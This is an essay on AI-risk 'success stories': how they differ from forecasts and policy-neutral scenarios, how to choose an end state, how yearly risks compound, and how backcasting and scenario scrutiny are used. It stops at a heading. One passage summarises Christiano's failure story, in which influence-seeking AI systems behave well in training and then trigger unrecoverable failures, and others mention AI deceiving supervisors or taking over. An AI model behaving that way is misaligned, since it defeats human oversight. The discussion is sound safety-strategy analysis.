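# Success stories for the transition to transformative AI, and what they show about the factors that reduce risk

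## What success stories are and why people write them

In AI risk research, a success story describes how the world could get through the arrival of extremely powerful AI without a catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah sketched a short one around 2019. In his story, developers build AI systems with a good grasp of common sense and social norms. People use these systems as tools to make better decisions and invent better technologies, and progress speeds up until it would look to someone living today like the work of a superhuman intelligence. Humans stay in charge of the direction of this progress. If they still want a machine that pursues their values without supervision, they take the time to work out what those values are, and then solve the hard technical problem of making such a machine safe before they build it.

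Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, asked Shah whether his story also needed strong global coordination to stop somebody else from building a dangerous system in the meantime. Shah replied that he could imagine either answer. The story might not need much coordination if tools of this kind can compete with less careful designs, but it would need a great deal if powerful and dangerous systems turn out to be very easy to build. People hope to learn from success stories, as in this exchange, what has to be in place for things to go well.

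### The basic terms

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, however the technology works. *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, an essay from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the example of AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving a change of that size. The AI only has to be able to work without them. Human scientists might well keep working alongside it, and work faster with its help.

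An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and a capable enough one might do so even if people tried to stop it.

An existential catastrophe is one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, but writers disagree about which outcomes count. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (AI systems hold political power, but people may still run their own private lives). Its definition of existential risk excludes loss of control alone. A reader who regards permanent government by machines as a disaster will therefore count some of the paper's survival stories as failures.

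A success story describes the steps by which the transition to TAI goes well, and a failure story describes the steps by which it ends in catastrophe. Later authors modelled their failure stories on *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they cannot, such as reducing actual crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures use increasingly powerful systems to pursue the measures, which drift away from what anyone wanted. Human reasoning slowly loses its influence over events, perhaps without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second part, some systems seek influence. They would do well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and would keep behaving well until a shock,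 such as a war or a serious cyberattack, set off a series of automation failures from which humans could not recover.

Christiano gives a reason for each step in this story, so readers who disagree can say exactly where. A success story should make this possible.

### Forecasts, utopias and scenarios without policy

A success story describes a future that could happen and that its author usually wants, whereas a forecast describes what its author expects. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published both. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, which Semafor summed up as a gloomy prediction of what follows if AI progress continues unchecked. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a success story in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post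 that introduced the scenario, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but maintains that it is plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo also discussed the most likely alternatives to the plan, some good and some disastrous, in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

This difference affects how one could show that such a document is wrong. Events can refute a forecast, but Plan A would not be refuted in the same way if the two governments never made their agreement, because it doesn't claim that they will. A critic would have to show that no believable route leads to the agreement, or that catastrophe would have followed even with the agreement in force. The second claim is much harder to check than a predicted date, because it is about a world that may never exist.

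A success story's low probability is not by itself an objection to it. Any detailed story is improbable, because each added step might not go as described. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Christiano acknowledged that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and the same is true of success stories. But a success story still has to be plausible enough that people might have to make decisions in the world it describes.

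Utopias fail for a different reason. They describe how good life is once everything has worked out, but not how to get there, so even a reader who likes the picture doesn't learn what to do next. They also commit to a view of what is good for people, which many otherwise sympathetic readers reject. Most success stories don't go as far as describing a good life. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, asks only for an end state in which the risk stays negligible and humanity can still choose among futures. It says explicitly that this end state leaves human flourishing possible but doesn't describe it.

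Scenarios that leave policy out on purpose are easier to confuse with success stories, because they aren't meant as predictions either. The UK government has produced two sets. One is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which contains five scenarios drawn up for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. *AI 2030 Scenarios* is "policy off", meaning that it describes no measures the UK government might introduce. It calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, but leaves policy out so that officials can test a proposal in each scenario, which wouldn't work if the scenarios already included the government's response. Most of the experts consulted believed that policy intervention would be needed to keep the risks in check, so the report also deliberately leaves out any scenario that is largely benign.

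They chose the scenarios without asking which future was desirable, which is the question the author of a success story starts from. They began with five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far nations cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative.

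The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a June 2026 update, uses the same method with six uncertainties. Its five scenarios run from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and developers put their race ahead of safety. The office gives no likelihoods. The scenarios leave out British policy but seem to include action by other governments, since international standards keep AI systems mostly secure in "Augmented Growth", perhaps the most comfortable of the five.

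An official could use scenarios to examine whether developers should have to open their systems to outside auditors. In Slow Burn, the audits might cost a little and find a few problems. In Take-Off, the auditors might face systems they cannot evaluate. The comparison is informative because nobody wrote the scenarios with the rule in mind. In a success story, the auditors are already at work, and they catch the dangerous system because the author decided they would. Success stories are therefore useful for proposing policies but poor tests of them. The Government Office for Science also separates these tasks in its 2024 report, which recommends stress-testing policies against the scenarios and, as a separate exercise, backcasting, in which a government chooses the future it wants and works backwards to a plan.

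*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents scenarios for where AI might go under different technical conditions and gives each scenario two endings.

### A short history

Wei Dai credited Shah with first using "success story" in this sense, and Shah recalled thinking along these lines by early or mid 2018. In 2019 Dai collected five such stories that had been circulating among AI safety researchers, summarized each in a few lines, and compared them in a table. Dai did this because researchers described their goal in much the same words, as safe and efficient AI, but meant different things. Dai suggested that asking each researcher for the story in which their work ends up helping would reveal these differences.

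Christiano had published his failure story in March of the same year, and failure continued to get more attention than success. Cappelen and colleagues observe that much of the writing on AI risk is about destruction rather than survival. They think this makes the sceptic's position too easy to defend, since a sceptic can call every destruction story speculative without having to explain how humanity survives. When they set out the survival stories one by one, those look speculative too.

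In February 2022, Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* asked what a realistic best-case transition to transformative AI would look like, and found that good answers were lacking. He thought the leading AI companies wanted to do the right thing with the technology but had very little to say about what that was. He also thought that a well-worked-out vision could quickly win their endorsement, and perhaps that of key people in government, and that this would easily be worth billions of dollars to donors concerned with the long-run future.

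Marius Hobbhahn and four co-authors took up the challenge in June 2022 with *What success looks like*, whose title reverses Christiano's. They quote Karnofsky's remark and give six short stories and a long list of measures that might help bring them about.

The next papers came from strategy researchers. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which Katzke wrote for Convergence Analysis in February 2024, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI, so researchers should judge strategies across several plausible futures. Later in the same series, Convergence Analysis borrowed the term "theory of victory" from military planning to mean an end state together with a strategy for reaching it. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out nine high-level views of how to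 get through the transition and the policies that supporters of each would favour.

Plan A came next, and the AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on it. Tremlett (2026), in a discussion thread also titled *AI 2040*, lists six authors for the scenario. Dai's stories were named after the kind of AI in them and hardly mentioned governments, but by 2026 governments took most of the actions in success stories.

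### What the stories are for

Hobbhahn and his co-authors set themselves four goals:

1. to understand better what positive scenarios could look like;
2. to understand what levers people have for making good outcomes more likely;
3. to identify subgoals worth working towards;
4. to make their own reasoning visible, so that others could correct it.

An author can meet the first and the last of these by writing clearly. The other two depend on a claim about causes, because a lever has to affect the outcome and a subgoal deserves effort only if reaching it improves the odds. The 2022 paper calls its helpful factors "catalysts" and defines them as factors with a plausible causal influence on the chance of a good transition. The question here is whether writing a success story can reveal such influences, which is harder to answer than whether the stories are useful. If an author writes that the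 great powers sign a treaty and that the world is safe ten years later, the treaty comes before the safety because the author put it there. To learn whether the treaty lowers the risk, one has to know how the same world would have fared without it.

People have other reasons for writing success stories, and these can be good reasons even when the causal claims are wrong. One is to help groups coordinate. Convergence Analysis worries that groups working on AI governance may be pursuing incompatible ends without noticing, and that a measure against one threat may undermine the defence against another. If each group stated its theory of victory, the conflicts would at least be visible. Convergence Analysis also says that aiming for one outcome is easier than avoiding several, just as a beginner at chess does better to learn one reliable arrangement of the pieces than to memorise every opening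 trap. This comparison makes success stories look slightly more reliable than they are, because chess players trust openings that people have used in thousands of games, and nobody has yet been through a transition to transformative AI. People following a plan towards a good end state would also still have to deal with every threat on the way.

People also write success stories to improve morale. One reader of Dai's collection reported feeling calmer after seeing the usual stories side by side, and added that there was "much more confusion to tackle". People who work on catastrophic risks probably benefit from feeling calmer, though a false story would calm them just as well.

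People also write success stories to communicate with outsiders, and Karnofsky's hopes for endorsement depended on this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the scenario to a general readership as a wish list and a positive vision. It may well not reach the people who would have to act on it. The first person to reply to Tremlett's thread said they had always struggled to understand who such documents were for.

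## Deciding what counts as success

Where a success story ends limits which factors an author can find by working backwards from it. Suppose a story ends on the day a company finishes the first AI system that is both transformative and aligned. The author would look for whatever made that system possible, such as better training methods, tests that expose deception, and enough time to run them. The author would have no reason to include inspections or a treaty, because the story ends before a less careful company releases a misaligned system six months later. A reader could wrongly conclude that only technical research matters, because the story ended too early for other factors to come up.

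Hobbhahn's *What success looks like* drew a similar complaint. In one of its stories, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected. A reader pointed out that this leaves open who builds the first aligned systems and what they do with them, and thought a full success story should answer both questions. The builders might have bad aims, or they might mean well and have no idea what to do next. The reply was that the criticism was fair, but that covering every problem would have made the post much longer. The objection is serious, because an aligned system will help its owners seize a country if that is what they intend.

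### Two tests for an end state

Convergence Analysis argues that AI governance should aim for existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible and stays so. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea at length in his book *The Precipice*. The forum post *What is existential security* explains that Ord divides the work into preserving humanity's potential, by getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it, by building safeguards that last. A success story that ends with the first aligned system covers at most the first of these.

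Convergence Analysis requires an end state to provide lasting security. It also requires the end state to keep humanity's options open, because a safe world could still be bad or mediocre, with no way to change it. It prefers an end state that gives people time to work out what long-term relationship with AI they want.

The two tests can conflict. Convergence Analysis considers three routes to security, one of which is an agency that uses advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. The agency might keep the risk very low, but if its designers made a mistake, perhaps nobody could correct it. The designers could leave humans in control of the agency, but then malicious or unwise people might use that control to get around the ban. To pass both tests, an author who chooses this ending has to explain how people could change the agency's instructions without a small group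 capturing it.

Authors also have to decide which risks to count. Convergence Analysis applies its tests to AI alone, and says that a moratorium on dangerous AI would guarantee security from AI for as long as it worked. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) rejects the common assumption that technological stagnation is perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, faster development can lower the total risk, because people find technical solutions sooner and because richer societies will pay more for safety. A success story that covers every kind of existential risk could therefore count a permanent freeze as a danger. Convergence Analysis partly agrees. It notes that advanced AI might help against nuclear, biological and climate risks, and says that if two strategies did equally well against AI risk, it might prefer the one that brings those benefits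 sooner.

### How yearly risks add up

If the annual risk of a catastrophe is a constant r, the chance of one within N years is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Making the annual risk ten times smaller only delays reaching that level, since at 0.1% a year the chance reaches 63% after a thousand years.

If the yearly risk keeps falling, the total risk can stay low. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. The yearly risks never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of catastrophe can't exceed their sum. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each year gives about 90.5%, so the total risk never passes about 9.5%. Ord uses the same series with centuries in place of years. He thinks people could keep the risk falling without working ever harder, because good institutions go on reducing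 risk long after people build them and humanity might run out of new dangerous technologies to invent.

A constant risk can also be acceptable if it is small enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Convergence Analysis asks for much less. It wants the "expected time to failure" to be several hundreds or thousands of years. At a constant yearly risk r, the expected time to failure is 1/r years, which gives these totals:

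| Expected time to failure | Risk per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 years | 0.33% | 28% | 96% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 5,000 years | 0.02% | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

Almost nobody would call a 9.5% chance of catastrophe within a century negligible, let alone 28%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Convergence Analysis's own argument that any non-negligible risk makes catastrophe all but certain, given enough time. It is easier to defend as a standard for a temporary state, because the definition also allows for security that lasts only "long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future". If the expected time to failure is a thousand years and the planning takes fifty, the risk during planning is about 5%. But the story then needs another stage in which the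 risk falls further, and an explanation of why it falls.

Expected time to failure is a poor measure when the risk is falling. In Ord's series, the catastrophe has a 90% chance of never happening, so the expected time to failure is infinite, even though the total risk of 10% is about the same as that of a single century at 0.1% a year.

To find the factors that reduce risk, an author also needs to know where the yearly risk comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how to verify AI restraint, separates state hazard, which comes from keeping systems at a given level of capability, from step hazard, which comes from jumping quickly to a higher one. If H is the hazard accumulated over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the paper's baseline, where nobody slows development, the two hazards contribute equally and the probability is 75%. This figure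 results from how the model was calibrated and doesn't measure the real danger. The distinction still helps an author choose where to end a story. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues and falls only as people learn more about safety, so a story that ends when governments sign a pause ends with some of the danger still present. Continuing the story would let the author show how much research during the pause matters. In one of the paper's worked cases, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

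The risk might rise after the transition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which TAI is in charge and does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount every year. If it is 0.01% in the first year, 0.02% in the second, and so on, the total risk is just over half a percent after ten years and about 40% after a hundred. An author who stopped at ten years would probably claim success.

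### Whether success would be stable

Another reader of the 2022 stories found stable failure easy to imagine, since human extinction would probably be permanent, but was less sure what stable success would look like. The reader asked whether one aligned system would be enough for the field of AI safety to declare the job done. Hobbhahn answered that he expected a mix of approaches that never feels fully stable. Several actors would control the technology, most would follow some norms, and some organisations would work against proliferation. He compared this to nuclear weapons today "but on steroids", and said that a small disturbance could still make the system collapse. He thought a really stable outcome would probably need governance tough enough to stop all but one actor from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, or enough trust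 for the main actors to build it together. He saw no realistic scenario that felt more stable than today's nuclear order, and said this was not very reassuring.

Convergence Analysis says that nuclear deterrence does not amount to existential security, because it works only while the nuclear powers behave more or less rationally. If both are right, the most stable future that Hobbhahn found realistic would fail Convergence Analysis's test. This is probably because the 2022 stories stop at a point where the danger has receded for a while, not because the test is too strict. Given the arithmetic above, the test's number seems too lenient. A commenter on Convergence Analysis's post similarly expected that a few powers deterring one another would keep racing for more intelligent machines, so the balance would last only a few years.

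One person replied to Hobbhahn that keeping AI aligned for 50 to 100 years would be enough, and that people could deal with the later future when it came. Hobbhahn didn't think this was a good approach to AI safety. Whether it is a good approach depends on how much risk remains after the first aligned systems exist. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about how much weight to give the distant future, suggested that the risk of extinction from misaligned AI in the hands of bad actors could be 1–5% per century, even with an aligned AI defending the world. This is a guess that isn't based on a model. At a constant rate, the expected time to failure would be between 2,000 and 10,000 years, so a world under repeated attack from hostile AI could still satisfy Convergence Analysis's figure.

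### Survival, time to reflect, or a good future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok. An author who follows it can end the story once survival is secure. The rule is most convincing if nearly all possible futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because avoiding the worthless ones would then achieve almost everything.

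Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, argues against the rule with an example. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, with the subscript b for the world without the new government and x for the world with it. The gain from forming the government is

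(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

If K_b is 1, this is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. The world government improves the odds of survival but makes the future worse overall. The two effects would cancel out only if the risk it removed were 5%. An author whose story ends at survival would list the world government as a helpful factor and miss the loss in value. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, replied that Bostrom had called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, which cannot be true or false. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but the example still shows a case where following the rule of thumb would be a mistake.

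MacAskill (2025) claims in *Introducing Better Futures* that survival may be the smaller part of the problem. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, but a surviving humanity would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that value. Guaranteeing the best future for a surviving humanity would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

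The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If an ordinary happy future already had 90% of the possible value, guaranteeing survival would add 18% and perfecting the future only 8%. Many people would probably favor the 90% figure. Forethought concedes that, by common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed world of free and happy people for a small chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. The comparison also assumes that people could solve either problem completely. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is doubt about how much anyone can improve the long-run future, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant doubted that people working on these questions would ever be able to influence them, or that their actions could have effects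 lasting millions of years.

MacAskill wants a good future but doesn't try to describe one. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) warns that past utopias look dystopian to later generations, and recommends aiming instead for viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". It compares this approach to that of a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will help. Ord and MacAskill had earlier proposed a long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity debates what a good life is. Forethought treats this as one form that viatopia could take.

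This is more demanding than the open options that Convergence Analysis asks for, though the two sound similar. MacAskill thinks that few possible futures are truly good and that people are unlikely to converge on one even if nothing stops them. Forethought's provisional list for viatopia therefore adds that people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and that better arguments should win out over time. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, so some options have to close.

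Hobbhahn's idea of a joint project shows how the choice of ending changes the list of factors. Suppose several countries agree to build superintelligence together. If the story only has to end in survival, the author must explain why no country cheats, why nobody steals the system and why it is aligned. The factors would then be monitoring of computing power, information security and alignment research.

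If the story has to end with time to reflect and options still open, the author must also explain what restrains the project itself. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, because they decide whom it obeys. Checks on the project's board, tests for secret loyalties to individual leaders, and expiry dates on the founding agreement therefore matter. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years.

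An author who wants the world to be on course for a good future would have to cover still more, including what values the AI systems hold, what rights they have and who may claim the resources in space, which are almost all that humanity could ever use. Some factors would also change from harmful to helpful, such as the spread of advanced chip factories to more countries. An author concerned only with survival might want these factories in as few countries as possible, to make secret projects harder, but Forethought suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more of them, so that no single country ends up with all the power.

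## How a success story is built

An author who has chosen an end state still has to connect it to the present. The work divides roughly into five steps:

1. fix the end state;
2. fix the starting conditions, such as who leads in AI and how fast the technology is moving;
3. decide which actors will make good choices without any explanation of why they make them;
4. work out what happens in between, usually by reasoning back from the end;
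5. play the story forward from the start and check that each event would follow from the one before.

Playing the story forward usually turns up a problem, and the author then has to go back and change something earlier.

### Backcasting

Backcasting, or reasoning back from a desired end, comes from energy policy. In the 1970s, energy planners forecast demand by extending past trends. The trends rose steeply, so the planners concentrated on large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. The energy analyst Amory Lovins objected that future demand depends mainly on the policies people choose now. If he was right, planners who built to meet forecast demand were mistaking a result of their own decisions for a given. Lovins proposed describing one or more desirable futures and then asking which policies would lead there. He called this "backwards-looking analysis", according to *Backcasting for a sustainable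 future* (Quist, 2007). John Robinson named it backcasting in *Energy backcasting* (1982).

Robinson also turned the idea into a six-step procedure. The planner determines the objectives, turns them into specific goals and constraints, and describes the present system. The planner then lists the exogenous variables (the conditions the study takes as given), builds the scenario, and analyses its impacts. In the 1982 version, most of the work went into modelling the whole economy in the final year, and the planner derived a matching energy demand scenario from that model. If the scenario is physically inconsistent or does too much harm, the planner rebuilds it.

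Suppose a country wants to heat its homes without oil in thirty years, and an oil boiler lasts fifteen years. Shops must then stop selling oil boilers within fifteen years, and manufacturers must be making enough oil-free replacements by then. A forecast of oil demand would not have produced either deadline.

Robinson wanted backcasting to show how people could reach a desirable future, whether or not that future was likely. The subtitle of his later paper on the method calls it "a recipe for people who hate to predict". He also said that backcasts were not blueprints. Planners were supposed to produce several and compare how feasible the futures were and what each would mean for society, politics and the environment. An author who writes only one success story about AI can't make this comparison, which was much of what Robinson wanted from the method.

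Dreborg, whose 1996 paper helped define backcasting, argued that the method suits complex, persistent problems that markets handle badly and that need major change. It is especially useful when the dominant trends are part of the problem, because forecasters who extend those trends are unlikely to find a solution that breaks them. He also wanted a time horizon long enough for people to develop radical alternatives. The risk from TAI fits most of this description, but there may not be enough time to develop such alternatives. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years. An author who expects TAI in three years can't rely on a measure that takes ten.

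Another advantage for energy planners is that scientists and engineers can establish whether the physical steps are feasible, even if the planners don't know how to win political support for a policy, as the consultancy The Cynefin Co (2012) points out. Authors who write about AI often can't get this help. Nobody can yet calculate whether a reliable test for hidden aims in a very capable system is possible, so an author who needs such a test has to assume both technical and political success.

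Some backcasters begin by asking whether they need the method. Höjer and Mattsson suggested in 2000 that planners first compare the desired future with the best available forecasts, and work backwards only if current trends won't lead there. *Consolidating backcasting*, a review of the field by Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), describes a version of this check in which ordinary planning is enough if the goal seems reachable without structural change.

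AI researchers disagree about what this check would show for their own problem. Karnofsky thinks there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grows. He therefore prefers to talk about a playbook, meaning a set of measures that might each improve the odds, rather than a plan, which to him suggests near-certain failure unless several specific things happen. Others think the odds are so bad that people need something like a plan. The disagreement affects how an author reads a finished story, because on Karnofsky's view the world might survive the failure of any one step, while his opponents would expect such a failure to be fatal.

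The backcasting literature contains little guidance on how to reason backward. Quist compared four versions of the method and found that two have a separate backcasting step, but neither includes any tools for it. In a later version, Quist and colleagues ask what has to change, how it could change, and who would have to do it. A backcast that doesn't identify who would have to act easily becomes a description of a distant year. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) complain in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that the method often has only a weak link to present policy-making.

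### Starting conditions and nearcasting

Writing a success story also involves deciding what kind of world it starts in. The most important scenario variables include how soon TAI arrives, how suddenly, and how hard alignment is. Convergence Analysis cites a paper by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 variables yield 15,116,544 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios much as the Government Office for Science did, but with nine yes-or-no variables, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Its researchers ruled out, for example, combining an arms race between the United States and China with AI that cannot speed up AI research, because they thought governments would see too little to gain from racing.

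A success story needs only one combination of variables, but its author should say which one, because the variables interact. For example, most people worried about AI risk would rather have TAI in twenty years than in five, but Convergence Analysis points out that they might prefer the earlier date if alignment were easy, since they would get the benefits sooner. An author who treats delay as good in every world is therefore making an assumption, perhaps unknowingly, about how easy alignment is.

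Whether something is a starting condition depends on who will use the story. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine variables is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most dangerous AI development. A small company has to take the presence or absence of such an agreement as given, but a story written for governments that could sign it should treat it as a decision.

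Karnofsky's nearcasting settles most of these questions at once by supposing that TAI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Writers then don't have to guess what parliaments or companies will be like in 2050, and readers can check the setting against what they already know. But a nearcast goes out of date, and its lessons might not carry over if TAI arrives late, after institutions have had decades to change.

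Karnofsky's picture of success has two phases. In the first, someone builds AI systems that are safe and very powerful, at roughly human level. He thinks this could be anything from trivial to extremely hard. In the second, people have to keep anyone else from deploying dangerous systems, which remains a problem even when people know how to make safe ones. AI also has to stay aligned as it goes beyond human level.

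In the second phase, he hopes that careful actors will join forces until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. They would use safety standards and monitoring, do alignment research that makes it easier to be careful, and produce evidence of danger that might change some careless actors' minds. Safe AI systems could do much of this work, so a lead of several months could grow into a much larger advantage. This requires a long enough lead, since a company only three weeks ahead of a reckless competitor may not have time to do the research before the competitor's system is running.

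### Choosing whose decisions to stipulate

Karnofsky wrote two success stories in which the key actors make good decisions, and a later one, *Success without dignity*, in which they mostly don't. The first two describe what sensible people might do in each phase, but not how likely they are to do it. If the leading company stops to test its systems for six months, for example, that is a stipulated choice, meaning a good decision that the author gives an actor without explaining why the actor would make it.

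A reasonable rule is that a success story can stipulate the choices of the people it is written for but should explain everyone else's. A story that advises the head of a company, for example, is meant to show what would follow if they took the advice. It doesn't need to predict whether they will, because that decision is theirs. But if the same story also has a foreign rival stop its own work out of prudence, it assumes away a large part of the problem.

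A story written for everybody is therefore hard to assess, because every actor in it is also an intended reader, and all of their good decisions look like advice. The AI Futures Project's October 2025 post *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* focuses on one actor, describing the group's next big project as a scenario of how the US government should act. That project became Plan A, the largest application of the method so far.

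*Success without dignity* assumes much less. The communities and research fields working to prevent an AI takeover hardly grow in size or influence, and nobody makes a surprising discovery. Humanity may still survive, because the first human-level systems might be easy to align. Karnofsky thinks that if developers can train a system with accurate feedback, so that it has few chances to score well by deceiving its supervisors, it might well learn to do what they intend and not want to take over even if it could. He adds that a real chance of survival is obviously not good enough, and no reason to relax.

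Convergence Analysis would not accept *Success without dignity* as a strategy. It says that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and keep the risk falling over time. The story may well be plausible, but it doesn't guide action, because people can't choose how easy alignment will be. A strategy that works only if alignment is easy has the same defect. Convergence Analysis contrasts such strategies with strong international regulation, which people could work towards in many different scenarios.

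The two tests, plausibility and usefulness as a guide, conflict. Adding decisions for people to take can make a story more useful, but each good decision that nobody has a reason to take makes it less plausible. A story in which everyone behaves as they usually do is believable but contains little advice.

A story of luck is still useful as a baseline. If the world often survives without the good decisions in the other two stories, those decisions reduce risk less than they appear to. Karnofsky gives no figures in the three stories for how often that happens, so the comparison can only be rough.

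### Playing the story forward

The AI Futures Project proposes that anybody who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible, concrete scenario in which the policy makes the world better, a practice it calls "scenario scrutiny". Failing to write such a scenario is a serious warning about the policy, but succeeding is only a minimum requirement. The post compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client can use the blueprint to spot an unrealistic plan, but wouldn't award a contract just because a firm had sent one.

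Some proposals have very little substance. A call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI sounds good, but its author may not be able to say what this would look like in practice. Other proposals stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the post quotes the writer Gwern asking what the winner would then do during the year it takes China to catch up. A proposal may also rely on a bad analogy. Governments have retrained workers whose jobs disappeared, but an AI that can do all office work might soon learn the jobs that office workers retrain for.

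To find such problems, an author asks after every event what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Two countries that were racing until they signed a treaty will probably look for ways around it, so if they comply in the story, the author has to explain why. The AI Futures Project also runs tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a government or a company and pursues its goals. The resulting scenarios are roughly in equilibrium because each actor's interests were represented by a participant.

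The post gives an example from the group's own work. The group wanted a story in which the United States and China agree on a pause before either has AI that can outperform the best human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking the other side's compliance, much of which didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed which policies they thought were urgent now.

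This is probably the best evidence in the post that the method is useful, because it turned up a missing factor that could be recommended to real governments. But adding the factor only made the story consistent and didn't show that it would work. The pause now depends on a research programme that might fail or finish too late. An author can fix nearly any gap by having somebody solve the problem a few years earlier, so it is worth counting how many such successes a story needs.

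The second detailed example in the post is a policy of making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause, set in the world of *AI 2027*. The leading American company is using a system that makes its research fifty times faster, and doesn't know whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company may lose control of the system if it continues, but will lose its lead if it stops. The post identifies no way that a liability law would change what happens next, though such a law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier on.

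A supporter of liability could answer that this is the wrong scenario. If criminals misusing AI are the main danger, courts will still exist after an attack, and companies that expect lawsuits will take more care. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer, and also that liability might be only one part of a larger package. It suggests that supporters of a modest policy look for a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how far that scenario departs from their main expectations. A policy can therefore pass in one scenario and fail in another, so the result is informative only if the tester says which scenario they used.

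A reader of the post doubted that the equilibrium question makes sense when leaders act out of ego or on a whim, and mentioned President Trump's tariffs. A co-author replied that the world isn't really in equilibrium, but that the question is still a useful check. Needing a major actor to go against its incentives counts against a plan, though a good argument that the actor will be irrational in just the required way could overcome that objection.

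Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post, made what seems a more serious objection. The reader argued that every concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them, and who will comply without enforcement. If nobody has the legitimate authority to pause, verify or enforce during a race, the scenario is "fiction with incentives elided". The reader wanted authors to model who can act, when, and at what cost. Answering the equilibrium question covers part of this, since an author has to explain why people would obey an order, but not whether anybody was entitled to give it. Asking who would have to act, as Quist and colleagues do, would help, provided the answer names an office with the necessary powers and not just "governments".

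Writing a detailed scenario can also make its author overconfident, and readers can't easily tell which details matter. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

### An example: mandatory independent audits

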